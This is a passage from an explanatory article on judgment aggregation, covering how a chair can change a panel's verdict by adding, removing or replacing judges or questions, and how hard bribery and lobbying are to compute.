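# Control of judgment aggregation through the choice of judges and questions

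## How can a panel's verdict change when no judge changes an opinion?

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to connected questions into a single set of answers. Courts with several judges have to combine answers in this way, as do juries, promotion committees, arbitration tribunals and, lately, panels of language models that grade other models' work. Before a panel votes, somebody decides who sits on it and which questions it must answer, and those decisions can determine the verdict. *Control* means deliberately changing the verdict by changing the judges or the questions, while every judge keeps the same opinions and reports them sincerely.

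The study of judgment aggregation grew out of a legal puzzle. Kornhauser and Sager, in *Unpacking the Court* (1986), described a criminal appeal before three judges. One judge would reverse the conviction because the police coerced a confession, another because of discrimination in choosing the jury, and the third would uphold it. If the court votes ground by ground, each ground loses two to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges consider the trial defective. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), extended the puzzle to any group answering connected questions and modeled it formally. The idea of control came from the study of elections. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *Anyone but Him* (2005), trace it to a 1992 article in which Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how hard it is for the person running an election to make a chosen candidate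 win by adding, removing or partitioning candidates or voters. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, in *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation* (2012), asked the same question about panels of judges.

### The trial of Judge Don

Baumeister, Rothe and Selker (2017), in *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation*, tell a story about a corrupt court that contains most of the subject in miniature. Judge Don acquitted an alleged mafia boss of murder and now stands trial himself. Don goes to prison for five years if and only if two things are true: the money he took from the boss's associate was a considerable sum, and he kept a relevant piece of evidence out of the murder trial. Three colleagues, Alyson, Bill and Cadi, must therefore answer three questions:

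- *a*: was the sum considerable?
- *e*: did Don suppress relevant evidence?
- *g*: is Don guilty? (This holds exactly when *a* and *e* both hold.)

The sum was 3,000 Canadian dollars, and the evidence was a knife in the victim's body with the boss's fingerprints on it. Alyson finds both points obvious. Bill agrees about the knife but thinks the sum is trivial. Cadi takes the sum seriously but recalls that machine-gun fire killed the victim, which makes the knife irrelevant.

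| | *a*: considerable sum | *e*: evidence suppressed | *g*: guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyson | yes | yes | yes |
| Bill | no | yes | no |
| Cadi | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are logically consistent. Yet in the majority row, Don took a considerable sum and suppressed relevant evidence, but is not guilty of doing both. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

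This happens because different people make up the two majorities. Alyson and Cadi form the majority for *a*, Alyson and Bill form the majority for *e*, and only Alyson belongs to both. With more premises, there may be no one who belongs to every majority. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable, and each doubts a different one of these premises. So all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each premise passes by two votes to one.

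### Agendas, judgment sets and profiles

The *agenda* is the set of questions the panel must answer, along with their negations. Don's judges have the agenda {*a*, ¬*a*, *e*, ¬*e*, *g*, ¬*g*}, where ¬ means "not" and *g* means "*a* and *e*". A *judgment set* is the set of answers that one judge, or the panel, gives to the agenda. Bill's judgment set is {¬*a*, *e*, ¬*g*}. A judgment set is *complete* if it has an answer to every question and *consistent* if all its answers can be true together. A *profile* is the list of all the judges' judgment sets, and an *aggregation rule* takes any profile and returns the panel's judgment set.

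Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, but the link between *g* and the other two leaves only four consistent ones. Alyson, Bill and Cadi each hold a different one of these, and the fourth answers "no" to all three questions. The theory assumes that every judge holds a complete and consistent set of answers. The panel's set need not be consistent, and here the majority's set, {*a*, *e*, ¬*g*}, is complete but inconsistent.

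Any two members of {*a*, *e*, ¬*g*} are consistent with each other, but all three together are not. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, points out that majority voting can produce a contradiction only if the agenda contains a set like this, with at least three propositions that are jointly inconsistent although any smaller selection from them is consistent. A majority of consistent judges cannot contradict itself on a single question, or on several with no logical connection. So whoever connects the questions also decides whether the paradox can arise.

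### One profile, several verdicts

Under question-by-question majority, the judges vote separately on every question, including the sentence. In Don's case, the court's findings require a prison sentence, but the court refuses to impose one, so the result is unusable as a verdict.

The *premise-based procedure* avoids the contradiction by having the panel vote on fewer questions. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) defines it as a majority vote on the premises, from which the panel then infers the conclusions. Here *a* and *e* both pass, so *g* follows and Don is guilty. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the court would vote only on *g*. Don would then go free by two votes to one, but the court would have no collective findings to justify the acquittal. In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager held that neither method is always better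 and proposed that judges who meet the paradox openly vote on which method to use.

The *Kemeny rule* treats premises and conclusions alike and looks for the best compromise among the consistent sets. It measures how far apart two judgment sets are by the number of questions on which they differ (the Hamming distance), adds up the distances from a candidate set to every judge, and picks the consistent set with the smallest total. Grossi and Pigozzi, in *Judgment Aggregation* (2014), work through the sums for this pattern of answers:

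| Candidate outcome (*a*, *e*, *g*) | Distance to Alyson | Distance to Bill | Distance to Cadi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Bill and Alyson disagree about the sum and therefore about guilt, so their sets differ on two answers. Bill and Cadi agree about guilt but on neither premise, so their sets also differ on two. Each judge's set has a total of 4 and the all-no set has 5, so the Kemeny rule returns a three-way tie between the judges' sets. Don is guilty in one of the tied sets and innocent in two, so the court still needs a way to break the tie. The majority set has a lower total of 3, but it is contradictory, and the rule admits only consistent sets. When the majority's answers are consistent, the rule returns them.

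Duddy and Piggins, whose argument Grossi and Pigozzi report, object that this way of counting can count one disagreement twice. Alyson and Bill differ over guilt only because they differ over the sum. Duddy and Piggins would instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into the other, which puts Alyson and Bill 1 apart instead of 2. On that measure Alyson's set has a total of 2, Bill's and Cadi's have 3 each, and the all-no set has 4. The tie disappears and Don is guilty, so the choice of how to measure disagreement is enough to decide the case.

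The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal, but researchers who study control usually take the rule as given and examine what somebody can achieve by choosing the judges and the questions.

### Independence

A rule satisfies *independence* if the panel's answer to a question depends only on the judges' answers to that question. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, states this by comparing two profiles. If exactly the same judges accept a proposition in both, the panel must accept it in both or reject it in both. Question-by-question majority satisfies independence because it uses only one column of the table at a time.

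The premise-based procedure fails this condition. Suppose Cadi comes to agree with Bill that the money was a trifle, and now answers "no" to everything. No judge's answer about guilt has changed. Alyson still says yes, and Bill and Cadi still say no. But *a* now loses by two votes to one, so *g* no longer follows, and the panel's verdict changes from guilty to not guilty. Baumeister and colleagues use this change to show the violation. The Kemeny rule fails on the same pair of profiles. Before the change, one of the three tied sets includes guilt. Afterwards, Bill's set, which rejects guilt, wins outright with a total of 3.

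List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet five conditions at once when the agenda, like Don's, contains two separate propositions and their conjunction. The rule would have to accept every possible profile, always return a complete and consistent set, give all judges equal weight, treat all propositions by the same standard and satisfy independence. Neither the premise-based procedure nor the Kemeny rule satisfies independence, so the answer about guilt can depend on what else the panel has to consider. A chair who can change the agenda may be able to exploit that. Keeping independence would not stop a chair who can change the panel, because new judges bring new answers to every question.

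### Lying, bribing and choosing the panel

Cadi could also have lied instead of changing her mind. Suppose she still thinks the sum considerable but cares only that Don goes free. Under the premise-based procedure, she can get that result by reporting "no" on *a*, and Bill could do the same by denying that the evidence mattered. Such insincere voting is called *manipulation*. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues describe the same temptation in *Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Judgment Aggregation for Premise-Based Quota Rules* (2014). Their example is a football referee who saw a foul, but outside the penalty area, and can prevent a penalty by denying the foul too. But Dietrich and List showed that a judge who cares only about getting the reasons right, whatever the conclusion, gains nothing by lying under this procedure.

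In *bribery*, an outsider pays some of the judges to report different answers. The formal version gives the briber a budget, usually a maximum number of judges. Don's friends would need to bribe only one of the three judges, and any of them would do, because under the premise-based procedure each premise passes by a single vote and every judge supports at least one premise.

In *control*, the *chair*, who may want a particular outcome, interferes by deciding who judges and what the panel must answer. In the story, the chair is the chief judge, Zoe, who assigns judges to cases and is secretly the mafia boss's lover. The chair cannot change the judges' opinions. Hemaspaandra and colleagues describe the chair in an election as facing preferences that are "fixed and unchangeable" and working only through procedure and access. Nobody lies or takes money, so comparing every ballot with the judge's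 real opinion would reveal nothing wrong.

The standard model also assumes that the chair knows every opinion in advance. Hemaspaandra and colleagues think this is natural for small groups such as a university department, where after much discussion most people know where everyone stands. They also argue that if the chair's task is provably hard with full information, it is also hard in natural models where the chair knows less. In a large panel of strangers, though, the chair is unlikely to know every opinion.

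The chair has four levers over the judges:

- *Adding judges*, from a pool of available candidates. Parties to an arbitration do this when they opt for several arbitrators over one.
- *Deleting judges*, up to some limit. Lawyers do it when they strike people from a jury.
- *Replacing judges*, which means removing some and seating the same number of others, as happens after a successful challenge to an arbitrator.
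- *Grouping judges*, so that each group decides only its own share of the questions.

Over the questions there are also four:

- *Adding questions* to the agenda.
- *Deleting questions* from it. De Haan (2016), in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, studied both adding and deleting.
- *Merging questions* into a bundle, to which each judge must give one answer.
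- *Swapping premises*, which Grossi and Pigozzi illustrate with a chair who replaces one premise by another that the judges' existing opinions already settle.

Zoe can save Don by adding two carefully chosen judges, which reverses the premise-based verdict. Under the Kemeny rule, she only needs to drop the question about the money.

### What the chair wants

Whether control has succeeded depends on what the chair wants. Baumeister and colleagues represent this as a consistent set *J* of wanted answers. The set may be incomplete, since a chair may care about only some of the questions.

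With the *exact* goal, the chair succeeds only if the new outcome contains every answer in *J*, the set of answers she wants. With the *improvement* goal, the new outcome only has to disagree with *J* on fewer questions than the old one did. Say Zoe wants "no" on all three questions and the premise-based outcome is "yes" on all three, a distance of 3. If an intervention produces "no" on the sum, "yes" on the evidence and "no" on guilt, the distance falls to 1, so she has achieved the improvement goal but not the exact goal. If she wanted only ¬*g*, she has achieved both. The two goals always coincide when the chair wants a single answer that the panel has so far refused.

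When the Kemeny rule produces a tie, de Haan counts the exact goal as met only if every tied set contains the wanted answers. By that standard, the original profile does not give Zoe the acquittal she wants, even though two of the three tied sets would acquit Don.

The improvement goal has its own weakness because it gives every wanted answer the same weight. Baumeister and colleagues consider a version of Bill who wants *e* and ¬*g*. The all-yes outcome accepts the evidence but convicts Don, while Cadi's set acquits Don but dismisses the evidence. Each misses one wanted answer, so a count of disagreements makes Bill indifferent between them, even if he feels strongly about sending a colleague to prison. Weighting the questions can fix this if someone knows the right weights. Dietrich and List introduced a more cautious criterion, which ranks one outcome above another only if it has every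 wanted answer that the other has and at least one more. This criterion doesn't determine whether Bill prefers conviction or acquittal.

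## What can be achieved by adding, removing or replacing judges?

What Zoe can achieve in Don's trial by changing the judges depends on which judges are available, how many changes she can make and which answers she wants. In 2012 Baumeister and colleagues turned this into three *decision problems*, each with a yes-or-no answer. All three start from an aggregation rule *F*, the profile *T* of the sitting judges, a set *J* of wanted answers and a limit *k* on the number of changes. The problems of adding and replacing judges also require a pool *S* of possible judges.

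- *Adding judges:* does the pool contain a group *S′* of at most *k* judges such that *J* ⊆ *F*(*T* ∪ *S′*)?
- *Deleting judges:* is there a group *T′* of at most *k* sitting judges such that *J* ⊆ *F*(*T* \ *T′*)?
- *Replacing judges:* are there a group *T′* of sitting judges and a group *S′* from the pool, equal in size and with at most *k* members each, such that *J* ⊆ *F*((*T* \ *T′*) ∪ *S′*)?

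The symbol ⊆ means that the outcome contains every wanted answer, so these problems are for the exact goal. For the improvement goal, the condition becomes *H*(*J*, *F*(new panel)) < *H*(*J*, *F*(*T*)), where *H* counts the wanted answers that an outcome contradicts.

### The three levers in Don's case

Zoe has three candidates in the story. Elena would answer no to everything and Felix yes to everything, while George shares Bill's view that the sum was trivial and the evidence relevant. The table shows what some of the possible panels decide under the premise-based procedure. In panels with an even number of members, a tie on a premise counts as no.

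| Change | Yes on *a* (sum) | Yes on *e* (evidence) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | guilty |
| Elena and George join | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | not guilty |
| Elena joins | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | not guilty |
| Bill leaves | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | not guilty |
| Bill and Cadi leave | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | guilty |
| George replaces Alyson | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | not guilty |
| George replaces Bill | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | guilty |

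Zoe appoints Elena and George, and Don goes free because only two of the five judges now think the sum considerable. Baumeister and colleagues write that she needs at least two new judges. That is right if the panel must keep an odd number of members, but when ties count as no, either Elena or George is enough alone. If Zoe wanted a no on all three questions, she should appoint only Elena, whose votes produce a tie on both premises. Adding George, who votes yes on the evidence, would change the result on that premise to yes.

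Removing any one of the three sitting judges also frees Don. This holds even for Bill, who would acquit, because he is one of only two judges who consider the evidence relevant, and without him the vote on that premise is tied. If Cadi is removed as well as Bill, Alyson sits alone and convicts. Replacing Alyson with George frees Don, because Cadi is then the only judge who takes the sum seriously. Replacing Bill with George changes nothing because the two men give the same answers.

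### How many changes one question takes

Suppose that *y* of *n* judges say yes to a question, which passes only if more than half of them do. The margin between yes and no is *y* − (*n* − *y*) = 2*y* − *n*, and the question fails once the margin is zero or less. Adding a judge who says no, or removing one who says yes, lowers the margin by one, so a chair who wants the question to fail needs 2*y* − *n* additions or the same number of deletions. Replacing a judge who says yes with one who says no lowers the margin by two, so half as many replacements, rounded up, are enough.

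With seven yes-votes among nine judges, the margin is 5. To break this majority, the chair has to add five opponents, remove five supporters, or replace three supporters with opponents. On Don's panel each premise has a margin of 1, so adding, removing or replacing a single judge can free him.

Getting a rejected question accepted takes slightly more, because a tie isn't enough. The chair must add *n* − 2*y* + 1 supporters, remove as many opponents, or replace half as many opponents (rounded up) with supporters. Removing judges can never overturn a unanimous decision, because those who remain still agree. Adding or replacing judges works only if the pool has enough judges who give the answer the chair wants.

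### Each judge brings a full set of answers

With several questions, the chair can no longer choose judges one by one, because a judge who helps her on one question may hurt her on another. Don's two premises both have a margin of +1. Elena would change both margins by −1, while George would change the first by −1 and the second by +1. The chair has to find a group whose combined changes give every margin she cares about the sign she wants.

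The difficulty depends a lot on which verdict the chair wants. Guilt requires both premises, so Zoe has to defeat only one of them to prevent a conviction. She can do the sum above for each premise and attack the one that takes the fewest changes, which would stay easy even with hundreds of premises. A chair who wanted a *conviction* in such a case would have to get every premise through with the same few appointments. This is a covering problem, because the new judges must together supply every missing vote, and a judge who supports two premises that need votes may reject a third and leave it short.

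### Immune, vulnerable, resistant

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. The class *P* contains the decision problems that some method always solves in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class *NP* contains those where a method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Judge control under premise-based rules belongs to NP, because anyone who sees the proposed panel can quickly count its votes and derive the conclusions. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and whether one exists is the open question of whether P equals NP.

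Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced terms for control of elections that researchers now also use for panels. A rule is *immune* to a type of control if the chair can never succeed that way, and *susceptible* if she sometimes can. A susceptible rule is *vulnerable* if the decision problem is in P and *resistant* if it is NP-hard. Majority voting on a single question is vulnerable because the chair only has to count votes.

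The survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) summarizes what is known about several election rules. Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, is vulnerable to adding and deleting voters. The Schulze rule, which compares candidates in pairs and follows chains of victories, is resistant to both. The Borda rule, under which lower places also earn points, is resistant to adding voters if the chair wants to make her favorite win, but vulnerable if she only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning. Panels have the same kind of asymmetry, since the conviction is harder to arrange than the acquittal.

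### From a covering puzzle to a panel

Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by a *reduction*, which translates every instance of a problem already known to be NP-complete into an instance of the new one. For adding judges, Baumeister and colleagues start from *exact cover by 3-sets*, the problem of deciding whether, given 3*m* items and a list of triples of those items, one can choose triples that together contain every item exactly once.

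In an example with *m* = 2, there are six items, and the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6}. The translation creates one question for each item, plus an extra question, 0. The questions are logically independent. Three judges sit on the panel, and the pool has one candidate for each triple, who says yes to question 0 and to the questions for the three items in the triple.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
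|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sitting judge 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sitting judge 3 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Candidate {1, 2, 3} | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Candidate {3, 4, 5} | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Candidate {4, 5, 6} | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
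| Candidate {1, 5, 6} | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The chair wants a yes on all seven questions and may add at most *m* judges, here two.

1. At the start, questions 1 to 6 each pass by two votes to one and question 0 fails by one to two. The chair is a single answer short of her goal.
2. One new judge brings question 0 to two against two, which still counts as no. Two new judges bring it to three against two, so she has to fill both places.
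3. The panel now has five members, and every question needs three votes. Questions 1 to 6 have two votes each from the sitting judges, so each of them needs at least one more.
4. The two new judges bring three such votes apiece. That makes six votes for six questions, with none to spare, so the two triples must cover every item exactly once.

The pair of candidates {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} does this. The other five pairs fail. For example, choosing {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} leaves question 6 with two votes out of five.

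The general construction has *m* + 1 judges. One says yes to everything, one says no to everything, and the remaining *m* − 1 say yes to everything except question 0. Question 0 therefore has one vote and every other question has *m*. Adding *m* judges brings the panel to 2*m* + 1, and a question then needs *m* + 1 votes, so by the same argument the chair can succeed exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Since the panel can be written out quickly, a polynomial-time method for choosing judges would also solve the puzzle in polynomial time. The original outcome misses only one wanted answer, so any improvement is a complete success and the proof covers both of the chair's goals.

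Because these questions are unconnected, the hardness comes entirely from the fact that each judge brings a full set of answers. The same paper proves that on an agenda of this kind, with premises and no conclusions, no judge can gain by lying under a premise-based quota rule. So an agenda can be safe from dishonest judges and still be open to control by a chair who can work out which judges to add, remove or replace.

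### Other quotas

Many panels use a threshold other than one half. Under a *uniform premise-based quota rule*, the panel accepts a premise if more than a fraction *q* of its judges accept it. Under a *uniform constant premise-based quota rule*, the premise needs a fixed number of votes, whatever the panel's size. Selker (2021), in *Voting and Judgment Aggregation*, compares the constant version to a referendum that succeeds only if two thirds of all registered voters vote yes, however many turn out. This doctoral thesis includes a 2020 journal article that Selker wrote with Baumeister, Rothe and two other colleagues, and most of the known results on judge control come from it.

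The margin arithmetic extends to a general quota *q*. To defeat a premise, the chair needs *y*/*q* − *n* new opponents, or (*y* − *qn*)/(1 − *q*) departures among its supporters, or *y* − *qn* replacements, each rounded up. For seven yes-votes among nine judges, this gives:

| A premise passes with | Opponents to add | Supporters to remove | Supporters to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the votes | 5 | 5 | 3 |
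| More than two thirds | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Five votes, whatever the panel's size | no number is enough | 3 | 3 |

A higher threshold makes a yes easier to overturn. When the required number of votes is fixed, as in the last row, a new judge who votes no does not offset any yes vote, so adding judges can only help premises pass and deleting judges can only help them fail.

Even so, the constant rules are resistant, and the proof shows a second source of difficulty, which is the logic connecting the questions. It starts from the *dominating set* problem. Picture a map of towns and roads and a budget for *k* fire stations. Can a planner place them so that every town has a station or is next to a town that has one? In the translation there is a premise for each town, "build a station here", and each premise is one vote short of passing. Each candidate judge supports the station in one town and opposes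 all the others. The conclusion says that every town has a station in it or next door. A chair with *k* seats to fill can get this conclusion accepted only by finding a placement that works. No candidate does any damage here, and each one changes just a single premise, but the conclusion demands the right combination. (The published version also has a premise that no judge accepts. With it, the proof works even for a chair who has a consistent wish about every question.)

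This proof also bears on *parameterized complexity*, the study of whether a hard problem becomes manageable when some number in it is small. The natural number here is *k*, the number of judges the chair can add. The chair can try every group of *k* judges, but the number of groups grows roughly as the size of the pool raised to the power *k*. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some method solves it in a running time that is a function of *k* multiplied by a fixed power of the input's length. A large pool would then do little harm as long as *k* stayed small. Dominating set with *k* as the parameter is *W[2]-hard*, which researchers treat as strong evidence that no such method exists. Since the translation uses the same *k* for stations and for seats, adding judges under constant quotas is also W[2]-hard. Selker lists the parameterized questions for judge control in general as future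 work.

### When an observer does not know the chair's full ranking

An observer will often know which answers the chair wants but not how she would trade one against another. For such cases, the 2020 article uses a set of assumptions from Dietrich and List that are weaker than a plain count of disagreements. One of these is their cautious criterion for comparing outcomes, which the article calls "closeness-respecting". Under a given assumption, the chair *necessarily* prefers a new outcome if she prefers it in every ranking that fits the assumption, and *possibly* prefers it if she prefers it in at least one.

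| Assumption about the chair | She necessarily prefers the new outcome if | She possibly prefers it if |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted: only the wanted questions matter to her | never | it gives her a different selection of wanted answers |
| Top-respecting: getting all of *J* beats anything less | it contains all of *J* and the old one did not | the old one lacked part of *J*, and the selection differs |
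| Closeness-respecting: extra wanted answers are better if she loses none | it keeps every wanted answer she had and adds one | it adds a wanted answer, whatever she loses |
| Hamming distance: she counts disagreements | it has fewer disagreements | the same condition |

Suppose Zoe wants Don free (¬*g*) but would also like the court to uphold the importance of the knife (*e*), so that *J* is {*e*, ¬*g*}. The original panel gives her only *e*. Adding Elena gives her ¬*g* but loses *e*, so the number of disagreements stays at one. She possibly prefers this outcome under the first three assumptions, but necessarily prefers it under none. Adding both Elena and George gives her both *e* and ¬*g*, which she necessarily prefers under every assumption except the unrestricted one.

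For the majority quota, Selker and colleagues proved that control by adding or deleting judges is NP-complete in nearly all of these versions, and also for the exact goal. The results hold whether the chair has a wish about every question or cares only about conclusions. There are two exceptions. The rule is immune to necessary control under unrestricted preferences, but only because too little is known about the chair's preferences for any change to be a sure improvement. And if *J* answers every question, possible control is in P under the unrestricted and top-respecting assumptions. Almost any change might then please the chair, so it is enough to check whether she can flip some premise, using the margin arithmetic.

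Selker and colleagues adapt the same construction to different versions of the problem. To get from closeness-respecting preferences to Hamming distance, for instance, they add a question to the agenda that joins all the wanted answers the chair already has, along with enough reworded copies of it that losing even one of those answers would create more disagreements than she could remove elsewhere. A chair who counts disagreements then behaves like one who refuses to give up any answer she already has, so the hardness result also holds for Hamming distance.

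The results for constant quotas follow much the same pattern. So do those for replacing judges under any quota, because replacement keeps the panel's size fixed, which makes uniform and constant quotas equivalent. In these settings, the article leaves open only the exact goal when *J* answers every question. It leaves most cases open for adding and deleting judges under uniform quotas other than one half.

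### When the chair can try every panel

A resistance result describes the worst case as pools and agendas grow, which a particular chair may never face. A chair choosing five language models from a pool of 20 has 20!/(5! × 15!) = 15,504 possible panels. If she already has every model's answers, a computer can tally all of these panels in moments and list the ones that give the result she wants. Choosing five models from 100 gives about 75 million panels, which is still feasible to check. Choosing 20 from 100 gives about 5 × 10²⁰, too many to try one by one, but a faster method might well exist for the cases that come up in practice. Selker calls the protection that NP-hardness provides "rather limited" for this reason and asks for research on typical cases. Conversely, for some voting rules, a successful attack is hard to find even though it is easy to decide that one exists, provided that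 factoring large numbers is hard.

Small panels are a weaker defense against the chair than against a dishonest judge. Baumeister and colleagues proved that exact manipulation, in which one judge lies to obtain all the answers she wants, is NP-complete with only three judges. A liar can report any consistent set of answers, and the number of such sets doubles with every additional premise. The chair cannot change the candidates' answers, so when the pool is small she has only a few panels to check, however long the agenda.

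### Judges under the Kemeny rule

All these hardness results concern premise-based quota rules. Under the Kemeny rule, even computing the verdict is NP-hard in general, so a chair may struggle to predict the effect of a change. On a small panel, she can calculate the distances by hand. If George joins Don's three judges, Bill's set has a total distance of 4 and the other three consistent sets have 6 each, so the original tie disappears and Don is acquitted. If Elena joins instead, Alyson's set has 7 and the other three tie at 5. Don is acquitted under all three, which meets even the strict standard for ties that de Haan uses.

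The general complexity of the chair's problem under this rule appears to be an open question. De Haan's results on control cover only the choice of questions. The more recent *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*, by Conati, Niskanen and colleagues, studies manipulation and bribery rather than control. The 2025 survey's reference list includes only two works on control in judgment aggregation, the 2020 article and de Haan's paper.

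## How does buying judges' opinions differ from choosing the judges?

A briber keeps the same judges and dictates what some of them report, while a chair who replaces judges has to accept the new judges' own opinions. In Baumeister and colleagues' example of bribery, Don sat with Bill and Cadi in a mafia boss's murder trial a year before his own trial. The knife was the only evidence against the boss. An associate of the boss agreed to pay Don 6,000 dollars for his vote and gave him half in advance. Don expected Cadi to dismiss the knife sincerely once the pathologist testified that it had not caused the death, so the mafia needed to buy only Don's vote to outvote Bill.

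Unlike control, bribery leaves a ballot that does not match the judge's opinion, and it requires a judge who will take the money.

### Whole judgment sets and single answers

The formal problem has the same elements as judge control, including the limit *k*, and the same exact and improvement goals. In *bribery*, the briber may rewrite up to *k* whole judgment sets, each of which must remain complete and consistent. In *microbribery*, she may change up to *k* individual answers on premises, anywhere in the profile, and the judges' conclusions change to match.

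One microbribe is enough to acquit Don under the premise-based procedure, for example a "no" from Cadi about the sum.

Suppose Don's friends want a "no" on all three questions, not just an acquittal. The same microbribe already meets the improvement goal, since only the answer about the evidence still differs from what they want. The exact goal takes two microbribes, one for each premise. A single bribe for a judge's whole judgment set can also achieve it, but only if Alyson is the judge who accepts. Bill and Cadi disagree with each other on both premises, so Alyson's vote settles both, while Bill's settles only the question about the evidence and Cadi's only the one about the money.

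### Bribery as replacement from an unlimited pool

Bribing a judge has the same effect on the profile as replacing that judge with someone who sincerely holds the dictated opinions. Bribing up to *k* judges is therefore equivalent to replacing up to *k* judges from a pool in which at least *k* candidates hold each consistent judgment set. Under any rule that treats judges alike, a briber can achieve any outcome that a chair could achieve by replacing the same number of judges, because the briber can dictate the answers the new judges would have given.

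The chair may not be able to get the same result as a briber, because her pool may not include a judge with the opinions she needs. If Elena, who answers "no" to everything, were unavailable, Zoe would have only Felix and George to choose from. Both consider the evidence relevant, so no single replacement could produce a "no" on all three questions. A briber could still get that result by paying Alyson to give Elena's answers.

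This extra freedom also makes the briber's problem harder to solve than the chair's. Like a lying judge, the briber has to search among judgment sets whose number doubles with each added premise.

### Whom to bribe, and what to have them say

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that, unless the questions are "simple" in a technical sense, every rule that accepts all profiles, always reaches a rational outcome and meets two conditions of equal treatment will sometimes let a judge change an answer in her favor by misreporting. A briber can exploit the same openings by paying the judge to misreport. Researchers have therefore looked to computational difficulty for protection. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which applies the theory of bribery to AI benchmarks, restates Bartholdi and colleagues' argument that manipulation is a real threat only if the best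 move is easy to compute.

Baumeister and colleagues proved that bribery and microbribery are NP-complete for both goals under the premise-based procedure. The difficulty comes from having to decide both whom to pay and what to have them say.

Bribery for the improvement goal remains NP-complete with only three judges, even though there are few choices of whom to bribe. It is also NP-complete when the number of bribes is fixed. This is because the conclusions may be complicated formulas, and finding premises that give the results the briber wants can be as hard as any problem in NP.

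Microbribery for the exact goal is easy if the briber wants a particular outcome for every premise, or if she cares only about premises. She can then count how many more votes each premise needs and add up the counts. In Don's trial the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The problem is hard when she wants certain conclusions and must work out which premises would lead to them, and again three judges are enough to make it NP-complete.

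The 2012 paper also lists microbribery as NP-complete when the number of microbribes is a fixed constant. As worded, this cannot be right unless P equals NP. With two microbribes, for example, a computer can try every pair of premise answers in the profile, and the number of pairs grows only as the square of the profile's size.

### Lobbying when the questions are unconnected

If an agenda contains only premises, the briber knows to dictate the answers she wants, but she still has to choose which judges to bribe. Political theorists and computer scientists call this case *lobbying in multiple referenda*. Baumeister and colleagues give the example of a town voting on a new hospital and a new bridge, where a building contractor wants both contracts and has money to bribe some of the citizens.

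The votes form a table with a row for each voter and a column for each referendum. The lobby may rewrite *k* rows and wants a majority for its side in every column. *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda*, by Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2014), includes a small example, in which 1 means that the voter already agrees with the lobby:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 |
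|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes still needed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The lobby needs two more votes on each of the last two issues, so one bribe can't be enough. Bribing voters 1 and 3 works, as does any other pair that leaves out voter 2, who already agrees with the lobby on everything. In a large table, a voter who would help on one issue may already be on the lobby's side on another where it is short of votes. The lobby then faces a covering problem like that of a chair who adds judges. (A chair who merges questions works on the columns of the same table.)

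Christian, Fellows and colleagues (2007), in *On Complexity of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda*, proved that the lobbying problem is W[2]-complete when the parameter is the number of voters the lobby can influence, so it is not known to be fixed-parameter tractable in that number. Since lobbying is a special case of exact bribery under the premise-based procedure, exact bribery is W[2]-hard in the number of bribes. Christian and colleagues concluded that lobbying under direct democracy is "virtually impossible", even for a lobby that knows every voter's preferences.

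That conclusion is too strong for ballots with few questions. Bredereck and colleagues showed that lobbying is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of issues, which means it can be solved efficiently when there are few issues, even if there are many voters. They also gave a greedy algorithm, which chooses the voters to pay by taking the option that looks best at each step. It always finds the cheapest solution when there are fewer than five issues, and it performed well in their tests on larger cases.

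### When the conclusions are short

Many hardness proofs for connected questions use long or complicated conclusions that a real panel might never face. In *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas*, Bredereck and Luo (2024) studied the case where every conclusion is a *clause*, meaning premises or their negations joined by "or".

In one example, the head of a funding committee asks three experts whether a startup has strong competitors, cult potential, a marketable product and high profitability. She considers the startup able to enter the market if it has no strong competitors *or* has cult potential.

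| | Strong competitors | Cult potential | Marketable | Profitable | Can enter the market |
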